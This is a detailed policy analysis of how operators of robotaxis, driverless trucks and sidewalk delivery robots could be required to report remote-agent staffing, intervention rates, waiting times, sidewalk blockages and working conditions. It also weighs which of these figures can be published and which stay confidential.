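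The tool participants used made almost as much difference. Workload averaged 6.06 when they chose from paths that the software suggested, but 9.74 when they had to draw a path with the mouse. An agent with good software and several cars to help may therefore be under less strain than one with poor software and fewer cars. The number of vehicles per agent does not capture this difference. However, the participants were novices with an average age of 24, and the simulation had no signal delay.

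*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the monitoring study that California's Assembly staff used to judge the one-to-three ratio, tested 24 people in 15-minute trials. Its abstract reports that they could handle brief surges to nine cars, but Coventry University's summary, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The two summaries may differ because they emphasise different measures, but the discrepancy makes nine a shaky basis for a legal limit.

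In a second paper on the same experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help (a correlation of 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 54% of the unnecessary interventions. The car's message had the strongest influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the car asked for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

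This supports Waymo's practice of having agents respond to requests instead of watching cars. It also means an intervention rate can depend on how patient the staff are. Zoox told Markey that its agents monitor the fleet as well as answer requests, but get involved only when a vehicle requests help. If an operator's agents can step in without a request, the operator should count those interventions separately.

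Some improvements require no extra staff. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 participants watched for hazards facing ground and aerial vehicles. Touch signals improved their situational awareness without adding to their workload.

Fatigue over a whole shift is harder to study. Ahlström's *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* examined staff on board shuttles, not remote agents. They were generally alert enough, but when a situation called for a glance, they failed to look left 21% of the time, right 38% and behind 58%. People can evidently feel awake and still miss things. May Mobility's questionnaire, on which agents report before each shift whether they are well rested, would not detect such lapses.

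Cameras and software might detect when remote staff are inattentive. SAFER, a Swedish traffic-safety research centre, has explored whether systems that detect distracted or sleepy drivers could also monitor remote staff, and Tesla says its software already detects inattention. An operator that uses such a system should have to tell its remote staff what the system records and whether they can lose their jobs because of it.

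None of these experiments followed remote agents through a full shift of occasional requests, so they don't show whether Aurora's 12-hour shifts are safe. If operators used their own records to report the accuracy of checked answers by time since the shift began, a regulator could see whether mistakes become more common late in the shift. The samples would have to be large, with about 2,300 checked answers from each part of the shift for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%.

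### The power cut and the arithmetic of queues

On December 20, 2025, a power cut that began with a substation fire affected about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo (2025) wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a surge of requests from the cars created a backlog and delayed some responses. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars obstructed firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

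People often misread two numbers from that day. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, not cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, which does not show how long any car waited for an agent. A reporting duty should require operators to record calls from officials separately from requests from vehicles.

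Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". A company can have enough agents on average and still fail in this way, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose 25 agents support 1,000 cars, a ratio of one to 40. In a normal hour, each car needs an agent once, for 30 seconds. The workload is:

1,000 requests × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 agent-hours

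Each agent normally handles 40 requests an hour, which takes a third of their time. If the power fails and each car needs help six times an hour, the agents receive 6,000 requests an hour, or 50 hours of work. They can answer only 3,000 an hour, so after an hour 3,000 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the back of the queue will wait another hour.

In general, if work arrives at ρ times the rate at which agents can do it, and ρ is greater than 1, the wait after t minutes of surge is:

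wait = (ρ − 1) × t

Here ρ is 2, so the wait grows by a minute every minute. If the questions also become harder and take 60 seconds each, ρ rises to 4, and a car that requests help an hour into the surge waits three hours. The original queue of 3,000 would take 90 minutes to clear after the power returned, because normal requests would keep arriving.

The ratio stays at one to 40 throughout. The average workload also looks comfortable, because the agents would be busy for only 40% of a day that included the one-hour surge. To spot the problem, a regulator would need hourly figures for requests per agent and waiting times.

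Real queues behave differently in two respects. Waymo's cars resolve many questions before an agent answers, which shortens the queue, but stopped cars can create more work. According to a commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who treats each request separately could send a car forward into another stalled car.

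The timing and difficulty of the requests, and whether agents had the right certifications, probably mattered more that day than the number of signals. If each of the 7,000 signals had led to a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 agent-hours. The roughly 70 agents whom Waymo reported having on duty in February could have done that in less than an hour if the requests had arrived evenly and every agent had been certified to answer them. Waymo's staffing on the day may have been different, and cars that were stuck probably needed longer help.

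### Ratios or response times

A fixed ratio is easy to check, because an inspector needs only a roster and a list of vehicles in service. It also keeps a company from cutting staff to the point where something goes wrong. In the example, a ratio of one agent to three vehicles, as in China's rules and the first version of SB 1246, would have provided 333 agents and prevented the backlog. But on a normal day those agents would have been busy just 2.5% of the time. Employing them would have been expensive, and boredom could have made them less attentive.

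Sharing agents between cities gives much of the same protection at a lower cost. Suppose the 1,000 cars belong to a fleet of 3,000, supported by 75 agents who can each help cars in any city. The ratio is still one agent to 40 cars. During the San Francisco surge, the whole fleet would send 8,000 requests an hour, which would keep the agents busy 89% of the time. They would be stretched but would keep up. Sharing would help less if an event affected several cities, or if only some agents had the necessary certification.

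Published ratios also go out of date quickly as fleets grow. Waymo's fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles by September 2026, according to Haddad in *Pessoas estão deixando vômito, fezes e até cabeças de porco*. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, the ratio would have gone from one agent per 43 vehicles to one per 57. That might mean that support had become less adequate or that the cars needed less help.

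A response-time standard addresses the outcome that matters to people stuck behind the car, and lets companies choose between more agents, better software and fewer cars. But a carelessly defined standard can hide the worst hour. In a 30-day month, the example's agents would receive about 725,000 requests, roughly 7,500 of them during the surge or while the backlog cleared. Even if all 7,500 were answered late, the company would have answered about 99% of requests on time. A standard should therefore apply to every hour, not to the monthly average. It should also count requests that a car withdrew while waiting. Otherwise the longest waits could disappear from the statistics, because a car has more time to solve its own problem when nobody answers.

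Speed targets can also lead agents to guess. A response-time standard would have counted the Austin agent's answer about the school bus as a success, regardless of its accuracy. Regulators should consider accuracy as well as speed, especially during surges.

California's new law already requires enough remote staff to respond immediately, but makes an exception when a wider network failure cuts the connection. The December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a similar outage, a company might invoke the exception for the hours the standard is supposed to cover. It should have to show which requests failed because of the network and which reached the operations centre and waited for a staff member.

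Past performance cannot show how a company would cope with something worse. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. A company could provide it through a stress test, replaying a surge with its actual roster and reporting the waits. The test should include what the company does when agents fall behind. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A rule requiring such reductions once waits passed a limit would protect the public better than a ratio, and would adjust automatically as cars improved.

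Staffing cannot prevent every gridlock. On July 4, 2026, San Francisco's robotaxis got stuck again. According to Guillaud, fireworks disrupted the cars and traffic jams drained many of their batteries. Remote agents cannot recharge a car, so the number of field staff and how quickly they arrived would have mattered more than the number of remote agents.

Ten weeks passed before San Francisco could publicly discuss detailed figures on the robotaxis that stalled during the December power outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on January 9 that Waymo was still withholding the figures. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that officials at a March 2 hearing cited Waymo's data on the stops. A standing duty to report hourly waits after any large surge would shorten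 that delay.

### Telling workers, regulators and the public

Two existing laws show how to disclose working conditions to people who can use the information. California's warehouse-quota law, Assembly Bill 701 of 2021, covers large warehouse employers, including those that hire through staffing agencies. They must give each worker a written description of any quota, such as the number of items to handle per hour, and of the possible penalties for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. A worker who believes a quota has done so can request the last 90 days of their own speed data, and the employer must provide it within 21 days. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

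The law does not apply to remote agents, but much of it would transfer easily. Under a similar law, agents would receive the target for handling time, the rules on decertification, and their own record of speed and accuracy. An agent who lost certification after a wrong answer could check whether the company had also been pressing for faster answers. The law would need one change for Waymo's workforce. A California labour agency would struggle to enforce an individual right in the Philippines, so the state could instead make vendors' compliance a condition of the operator's permit.

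The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people, such as food couriers, who find work through digital platforms. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives how automated systems monitor them, assign tasks and affect decisions about their work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. Platforms must also report the number of workers, their contractual status, average weekly hours and average income to authorities and workers' representatives, normally every six months.

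An operator that employs agents to support its own cars would probably not count as a platform under the directive. But its software assigns requests, times the answers and controls which tasks an agent may perform, and the directive regulates much of this. The directive also covers income, which Markey's questions left out. It gives information to workers' representatives, who can compare the company's averages with what their members experience.

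Neither law requires a public ranking. A reporting duty could divide the information according to what each group needs. Agents need their personal records and the rules that apply to them, regulators need enough detail to find causes, and the public mainly needs to know whether help arrives and whether staffing is changing.

| Subject | To each agent | To the regulator | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
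| Vehicles and requests per agent | Expected workload | Hourly figures by site and type of certification | Average and busiest hour for the fleet |
| Handling and waiting times | Own times and any target | Full distribution for every hour | Share of waits over a stated limit |
| Shifts and breaks | Own roster and record | Hours available for requests, night work and missed breaks | Typical and longest shifts |
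| Training and licences | Own certificates and their expiry dates | Training hours, licence countries and share of hours worked by new agents | Minimum requirements |
| Location and latency | What the system displays when the connection is poor | Typical and worst delays, and dropped sessions, by site | Countries and typical delays |
| Employer and pay | Full terms and how the company calculates bonuses | Pay bands and turnover, for employees and contractors separately | Shares of employees and contractors; pay relative to the local minimum wage |
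| Discipline | Evidence, reasons and a way to appeal | Decertifications and number of answers checked | Rules and annual totals |
| Stopping when tired | How to stop, and effect on pay | Number of stops, refusals and complaints | Policy and annual totals |

Public totals need to cover a minimum number of workers. May Mobility told Markey that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents, all in Ann Arbor, so reporting a single decertification or fatigue stop there could identify the agent to coworkers.

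## Applying the duty to delivery robots

Nearly all the figures so far describe robotaxis and trucks. A sidewalk delivery robot carries a meal at about walking pace and has no passengers. It can still need human help several times on one trip, and when it gets stuck, it mostly obstructs pedestrians.

Some driverless delivery vehicles use the road. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing Robomart's request for an exemption for its low-speed delivery vehicle. A duty written for robotaxis would suit such a vehicle with few changes. Sidewalk robots operate mainly under state laws and city permits. The federal crash reports and the DMV's immobilization reports concern road vehicles, so they are of little use for sidewalk robots.

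Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, two of the largest companies, told CBS News that their robots in Chicago cannot exceed 5 mph. At that speed, a 250-pound robot has about one four-hundredth of the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car at 25 mph. Serious crashes are therefore likely to be much rarer, so a reporting duty should place more emphasis on blocked sidewalks.

### How people support the robots

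Serve Robotics, a listed company, had more than 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to investors, describes remote agents who watch the fleet by video and help at road crossings or when a robot cannot find its way. Field staff go out to robots that are damaged or don't have enough battery to return.

Serve says that one agent can oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously", a phrase that leaves the number unclear. It also says that outside vendors provide some of its "remote piloting services", partly from centres outside the United States. The word "piloting" suggests remote driving, as does a safety feature that stops the robot if an agent's command puts it at risk of a collision. Serve's 380 employees are all based in the United States or Canada and do not include the vendors' staff, so a city that asked only about employees would miss the overseas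 agents.

Companies have legal reasons to be accurate in securities filings, but they write them for investors. Serve, for example, reports that it has had no "material safety incidents". A robot that blocks a kerb ramp for 20 minutes may not be material to investors, but it could force a wheelchair user into the road.

Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots made deliveries each day in the second quarter, and that its robots were available for a total of 9,809 hours a day. Both figures include indoor robots, which Serve operates in hospitals, so neither can be used as the denominator of a rate for sidewalk robots. The number of robots per agent also depends heavily on which robots a company counts. If Serve had 50 agents on duty, it could report 40 robots per agent by counting all 2,000 robots, or about 16 by counting only those making deliveries.

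Coco, which had roughly 1,000 robots in April according to Fortune (2026), initially relied more on people. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes remote pilots taking control at places such as busy intersections and construction zones. Sacra's investor note, *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, quotes Coco's management as wanting one person to handle several robots at a time. It also describes reassigning idle agents to other robots, even in other countries. If agents move around like this, the number supporting a city's robots will keep changing, so the city should ask for the total hours that agents spent on its robots and where those agents were.

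In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) announced a new model, Coco 2, which it described as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reports that it does not rely on remote drivers and can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph. A duty limited to sidewalks would not cover this robot when it used a street or bike lane. Coco should also report the old and new models separately while both are in use, so that a change in the mix is not mistaken for an improvement.

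Starship, another large operator, has more than 2,000 robots and has made 8 million deliveries, according to Sacra's *Ground Delivery Precedes Dedicated Infrastructure*. One blocked kerb ramp per 1,000 deliveries would mean 8,000 blockages. Starship and Coco are private and do not publish annual reports like Serve's, so cities cannot rely on securities filings for information about them.

### Kiwibot's workers in Colombia

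An older case shows why a duty should cover pay and location as well as interventions. Kiwi Campus ran delivery robots called Kiwibots in Berkeley, California. Moss (2018) wrote in *Kiwi Campus, a Colombian-Californian Startup, Is Rolling Out Autonomous Food Delivery* that company staff in Bogotá monitored the robots in real time and dealt with problems. The robots looked autonomous, and the company's website showed videos of their computer vision, but remote workers in Colombia were operating them for $2 an hour, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*.

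The company described the work differently. According to a profile published by NVIDIA, whose computers the robots used, each worker looked after three robots and provided "observations" with a latency of five seconds. A robot moving at 3 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time, so if the figure is right, the workers could hardly have steered around pedestrians. They could still have chosen a robot's direction or told it when to cross. A count of what they sent, by type, would have been more informative than calling the robots "autonomous" or "operated".

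The pay also affects how to judge the technology. At $2 an hour and three robots per worker, supervision cost 67 cents per robot-hour. A worker paid $20 an hour would have had to supervise 30 robots to match that. Kiwi could therefore afford a lot of human help and still offer cheap deliveries, and customers might have credited the software for the low price.

### What cities ask for

Chicago approved a delivery-robot pilot programme in 2022, and two city departments manage it jointly, according to *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, from the Chicago Mayor's Press Office. The permits require companies to report injuries, according to CBS News. The transport department told WBEZ that both departments also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve.

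Residents want to see more of this information. Josh Robertson started a petition asking Chicago to pause the programme until it releases data on safety and accessibility. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, he says he has received reports of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. These reports cannot show how often collisions happen, because they do not include the number of deliveries and people who have had trouble with a robot are more likely to contact him. Publishing monthly totals of collisions, obstructions and deliveries would help show how common these problems are.

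In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago, two days apart, according to AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users*. Serve said that all three of its sensor systems had missed the glass. Government Technology reported that the city confirmed the crashes and contacted both companies for more information. A crash report for robots should state whether an agent was connected, because a person watching by video might also have missed the glass.

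On August 31, several Coco robots jammed a sidewalk as they left their station. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration at such jams. Each robot may have been working normally, so a count of malfunctions could have missed the event. California's immobilization form already includes a question about whether the company had other vehicles stuck within 50 metres, and a robot form could include the same question with a shorter distance.

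Chicago will soon have a chance to add such questions. The pilot cannot continue past May 2027 without the City Council's approval, and one alderman has already held up expansion in his ward, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). When the city considered extending Coco's permit in 2025, a spokesperson told McDevitt that the extra time was to test the "viability" of the company's business. The next decision should also depend on how the robots affect pedestrians.

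Los Angeles asks for more information about remote staff. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) require companies that use remote agents to provide every agent's name and location, and proof that the agents have completed training. The list of names does not show how often agents intervene. Companies must also register their robots through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format for sending vehicle data to the city.

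The 2021 rules also count a robot as parked only after it has been inactive for more than an hour, which is much too long for measuring blocked sidewalks. They discourage disclosure too, because a company must pay the city's legal costs if someone sues the city for refusing to release the company's trade secrets. The city therefore has little financial reason to settle.

According to San Francisco Public Works, the city's testing permit requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot throughout a test and bars testing on streets with many serious injuries. An attendant that close can free a stuck robot in seconds. Data from these tests would be of little use for judging robots that travel alone on busier streets.

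The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Weight Limit Temporary Amendment Act of 2026*, a bill from May, would raise the weight limit to 250 pounds, not counting cargo, but would add no reporting duty. The limit in the 2021 Los Angeles rules is 100 pounds. Weight matters because a passer-by can push a light robot off a kerb ramp but would struggle to move a 250-pound one, especially if it brakes automatically when its power fails, as Serve's robots do.

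Miami-Dade County is considering speed limits for delivery robots and restrictions on idling and on where they may operate, according to Cabrera (2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). To enforce an idling limit, the county would need records of how long robots stand still, which it could also use to measure obstruction.

### Measures for a sidewalk

Companies should report the share of road crossings at which a person drove the sidewalk robot or told it to go. Much of the human help comes at crossings, so interventions per mile are a poor basis for comparing robots. A robot that crosses ten streets in a mile has more chances to need an agent than one that crosses two.

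The number of interventions per delivery is easy to understand, but it also depends on demand. Serve said its deliveries through Uber Eats fell in the second quarter of 2026. A robot can be worth running even when it has few orders, because advertising on the robots brought in nearly half of Serve's food-delivery revenue that quarter. A robot waiting for an order can still get in people's way, so companies should also report the hours their robots spend on public sidewalks.

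Blocking time could start when a robot stops on a kerb ramp or leaves less than a stated clear width, such as four feet. It should count whatever the reason for the stop, because a robot that is working normally can obstruct a person in a wheelchair as much as one that has broken down. A restaurant worker told ABC7 Chicago that robots waiting outside for orders sometimes took up much of the sidewalk.

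Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 deliveries and 10,000 street crossings in a week. Agents drive the robots across 4,000 of the crossings. They also free 100 stuck robots, each of which blocks the sidewalk for four minutes. Field staff collect another ten, each of which blocks it for 45 minutes. Passers-by free 40 more after three minutes each, without the company knowing. The company then updates its software so that the robots make every crossing by themselves, and nothing else changes.

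| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings with a remote driver | 40% | 0% |
| Logged interventions per delivery | 4.11 | 0.11 |
| Logged blocking time per delivery | 51 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Blocking time including rescues by passers-by | 58 seconds | 58 seconds |

The intervention rate falls by 97%, but robots block the sidewalk no less than before. The company saves a lot of labour and could truthfully advertise the improvement. Pedestrians would benefit more if field staff arrived sooner, because the ten robots they collect account for more than half of the logged blocking time.

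The company's records show 110 stuck robots when there were really 150, because help from passers-by can go unrecorded. If a pedestrian lifts a robot back onto its wheels and it drives on, the log may show only a pause. Software could flag some of these cases by detecting movement while the motors were off. Staff could also watch video from a random sample of long pauses and estimate how many ended with help from a passer-by. The company should report that estimate separately from its logged interventions, because the two have different margins of error.

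### Small companies and disabled pedestrians

Reporting costs the most per robot for small fleets, because a company needs much the same software to report on five robots as on 500. Los Angeles' permit fees follow a similar pattern. Under the 2021 rules, a company pays $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more, which is $2,000 per robot for a fleet of five and $100 for a fleet of 200.

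A city could use the same threshold of 50 robots for reporting. Smaller companies would report deliveries, injuries, field recoveries and every blockage longer than, say, two minutes. Larger ones would also report crossings, types of intervention, and agents' hours and locations. No company should be exempt from reporting blockages, because a robot blocking a kerb ramp causes the same problem whether its owner has five robots or 2,000.

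Large companies have a weaker case against reporting. Serve already tracks how many hours its robots are available, and its commercial partners require prompt reports of material safety incidents, so a city would be asking for more detail from existing systems. Serve does have good reason to watch its costs, since it lost $64.1 million on revenue of $3.2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

Coco's robots record hazards such as fallen scooters and construction zones, and Fortune reported that the company shares this data with BlindSquare, a navigation app that warns blind users about the hazards in real time. Coco should be able to provide the same warnings about its own stalled robots, and a permit could require it to do so. For a blind pedestrian on the way to work, such a warning would be more useful than a quarterly report.

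Disabled people also need the totals when a city decides whether to renew a permit. Serve Robotics tells investors in its *Form 10-K* that incidents involving disabled people have led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict sidewalk robots. A council without figures has to judge from complaints and viral videos whether such incidents are typical. A company whose robots rarely block anyone would also benefit from having figures to show it.

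Cities have their own reasons to want data from delivery robots. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities exploring data-sharing to improve access for pedestrians. In June, Los Angeles City Council requested a report on using data from delivery robots to help manage the city's assets (*Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). Robots probably often get stuck at broken paving or missing kerb ramps, which also stop wheelchairs. A city that collected the location of every blockage could use the data to regulate the robots and to decide which sidewalks to repair first.

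## Deciding what is published and what stays confidential

A map of every blocked sidewalk would help a city choose which paving to repair, but it would also show rival delivery companies where a fleet does most of its business. Robotaxi and truck operators objected on similar grounds when Senator Markey asked how often their agents step in. Such objections are sound for only some kinds of data, so a drafter has to decide field by field what to publish.

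### The operators' case

Waymo's letter makes the fullest argument for confidentiality. Waymo calls the frequency of assistance a trade secret and warns that publishing it would give rivals "deep insights" into its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. It also claims confidentiality for incident logs, operating manuals and the number of vehicles per agent. It cites national security only for incidents and internal policies, and commercial harm is its only stated reason for withholding the frequency of assistance.

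May Mobility claimed confidentiality over the same three questions, on frequency, incidents and policies. Tesla wrote that full answers would reveal trade secrets, but did not say which of its skipped questions this applied to. Nuro added that details could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy, but did not link either risk to a particular figure. Interiano offered Markey's staff a private briefing on Aurora's behalf.

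Several of these objections apply to publishing the information, not to reporting it to an authority. Waymo objected that a letter to a senator might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". A statute can provide that assurance, which removes most of the argument against reporting to a regulator.

The companies' own disclosures weaken the remaining arguments for confidentiality. Waymo and May Mobility treated the question about incidents as confidential, but Motional answered it, saying it had none. May Mobility also described how its vehicles authenticate commands, and Waymo described how its agents log in. The companies withheld the number of requests per mile, although an attacker would learn less from that than from either description.

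Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile had fallen "materially" over time, but nobody outside the company can check this without the numbers. Tesla does something similar with crash statistics. *Sens. Markey, Blumenthal Demand NHTSA Require Greater Transparency from Tesla* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a chart of "85% less crashes" for Tesla's supervised driving software, and includes a question about whether NHTSA has ever requested the data and crash definitions behind such claims. If a company relies on a figure in public, it should lose the right to keep that figure confidential.

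### What a rival could learn

An overall intervention rate shows a company's result but not how the company achieved it. If Waymo's rate fell from 40 answered requests per 1,000 miles to 30, a competitor could not tell whether Waymo had improved its maps or software, or had only set its cars to wait longer before requesting help.

Finer breakdowns reveal more to competitors. Suppose an operator releases new software every month, and its intervention rate over three months of equal mileage goes from 50 to 40 to 30. A table by software version and reason could show that the third release had nearly eliminated questions about construction zones. A rival could then follow the operator's cars through construction zones to see what they did differently. The quarterly average of 40 would hide both the decline and the construction-zone improvement.

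The number of vehicles per agent reveals labour costs, but Waymo has already disclosed enough to calculate that ratio and estimate the costs. If an agent costs $30 an hour in total, 70 agents cost $2,100 an hour. That is 70 cents per vehicle-hour across 3,000 vehicles, or about 88 cents per trip across 400,000 weekly trips. The true cost depends on wages in the Philippines, which Waymo has not disclosed.

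Waymo has a better point about foreign competitors. If every operator in the United States reports, each learns as much about the others as it reveals about itself, but a Chinese company that does not operate there would learn from the reports without revealing anything. This disadvantage is modest if the published figures contain only totals. American airlines have faced similar disclosure for decades, with the Department of Transportation publishing each carrier's delays and lost baggage.

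Security objections to publication are strongest for hourly staffing figures. Someone who wanted to paralyse a fleet could find the hour with the fewest spare support agents and block more cars than they could handle. Publishing the figures three months late would not prevent this if the roster repeats every week, so operators should report them only to the regulator.

| Data | What publication could reveal | Suitable treatment |
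|---|---|---|
| Overall rates of answered requests and remote driving | Pace of improvement and some labour costs | Publish every quarter |
| Recoveries and blocked lanes | Little that people in the street cannot see | Publish individual events |
| Vehicles per agent | Labour cost per vehicle | Publish quarterly average |
| Rates by reason and software version | Which problems a release solved | Regulator at once; public after two years |
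| Staffing by site and hour | When support is weakest | Regulator only |
| Conditions that trigger a request; operating manuals | Parts of the design | Regulator, on inspection |
| Login systems and network layout | How to attack the connection | Inspection on site, with no copies |

### What investors hear

A claim that disclosure would cause commercial harm is hard to believe if the company has already told investors the same thing. The closest example is Aurora, which told Markey only that the frequency of remote assistance "varies". In shareholder letters before its driverless launch, however, it published an "autonomy performance indicator", roughly the share of miles its trucks covered without needing help from a person on the spot. This is a different measure, since remote help did not lower the score. Still, Aurora evidently thought that investors could interpret a figure on human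 support, and that letting competitors see it would not seriously harm the company.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company listed in New York, went further, telling investors in 2025 that it was aiming for about 30 vehicles per remote assistant. It is unclear how that target fits the Chinese guideline of one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis, and the company may have been counting a different job. The announcement matters to a drafter because an operator in the same business regarded the ratio as good news to share.

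The reporting rules could therefore deny confidentiality to any figure that the operator, its parent or its affiliates have given to investors, customers or the press. The rules should also require the operator to explain any difference between that figure and the one it reports.

### How earlier disputes ended

#### Waymo and the DMV

The nearest precedent for a fight over assistance records is a dispute over Waymo's application for a California deployment permit. Somebody requested the application under the state's public records law, and the DMV let Waymo black out the parts the company considered secret. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV told Waymo it would need a court order to prevent release. Waymo sued the DMV in Sacramento in January 2022, and the next month a judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret.

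The passages covered how Waymo's cars handled certain conditions, when they handed control to a human driver, when company staff supported the fleet, and how Waymo dealt with disengagements and collisions. Some of this concerned remote support, but the passages explained methods rather than giving monthly counts. A preliminary injunction is also not a final ruling that every passage was a trade secret. Operators will cite the case against any release of permit files, but it is much weaker grounds for withholding a table of rates.

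In this case, the agency left these decisions until somebody asked for the records. As a result, the company chose the redactions, and the requester had to contest passages that only the company and the agency had read.

#### The Public Utilities Commission

California's Public Utilities Commission has been less willing to accept a company's claim that its data are confidential. Under the commission's General Order 66-D, the company must identify the specific information it wants withheld, give the legal basis, and support the claim with a signed declaration; a general statement that the data are sensitive is not enough.

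The commission's main dispute over confidentiality involved ride-hailing. In 2013 it presumed that the annual reports of companies such as Uber and Lyft were confidential, but in March 2020 it ended that presumption for future reports. Uber and Lyft then claimed trade-secret protection for much of their 2020 data. A December 2020 ruling rejected many of the claims but protected details that could expose individual riders, such as exact pick-up points, and the commission denied Lyft's appeal in June 2021. The same distinction is useful for robotaxis, since a count of stoppages per district can be published without revealing that somebody went to a clinic, as precise coordinates can.

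#### Tesla's crash reports

NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets companies claim three items as confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In the files NHTSA published during 2025, Tesla's written accounts were blacked out. Waymo says in its letter that it seeks no such protection, "unlike some other reporting companies", and Zoox says the same of its own accounts.

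The difference matters because Tesla's agents can drive its cars, and the written account of a crash would normally include any part an agent played, as Zoox pointed out to Markey.

Tesla also defended its position in court, after The Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In 2025, Tesla argued that competitors could use details such as software versions to assess its progress. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a version number, but not for withholding the fact that a car struck a parked vehicle while a person was steering it remotely. Waymo and Zoox have remained in business while publishing accounts of crashes. A separate field for the remote agent's role, which no company could claim as confidential, would avoid the problem.

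### Trade secrets in public-records law

Operators' legal case for confidentiality is stronger than their commercial one. Under California's trade-secret statute, information qualifies if it has economic value because others do not know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The information does not have to reveal a design, so even a bare rate of interventions could qualify.

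The privilege behind the trade-secret exemption in the California Public Records Act does not apply if secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". Federal law has become more favourable to companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), where a newspaper had requested data on food-stamp payments to individual shops, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that a company show substantial competitive harm to keep information confidential. Commercial information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

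If a statute only requires operators to file figures and leaves their release to public records laws, it will probably lead to years of argument over what can be made public. The statute should require publication and specify which data fields it covers.

The Constitution may require compensation if the state destroys a property right in a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data could be a taking of property if a company had submitted them while a statute promised secrecy. Companies that submitted data after Congress changed the rules had no such claim, because they knew the government might disclose them. A federal appeals court later used the same principle to block a Massachusetts law that would have revealed cigarette makers' ingredient lists for each brand (*Philip Morris v. Reilly*, 2002).

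An operator's manual is more like the cigarette recipe than the operator's quarterly intervention rate is. The safest course is to announce which fields will be published before the first reporting period starts, and not to release old files that an agency accepted in confidence.

### Can a state make a company say it?

The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. The most lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. Under that test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

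How far that leniency extends beyond advertising is less certain. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confined it to advertising and labels at the point of sale. The rule required companies to investigate whether their minerals had financed armed groups in Congo, and to describe some products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court struck down the required description because it amounted to a moral judgement, but left in place the duty to investigate and file a report.

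California falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. A state law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

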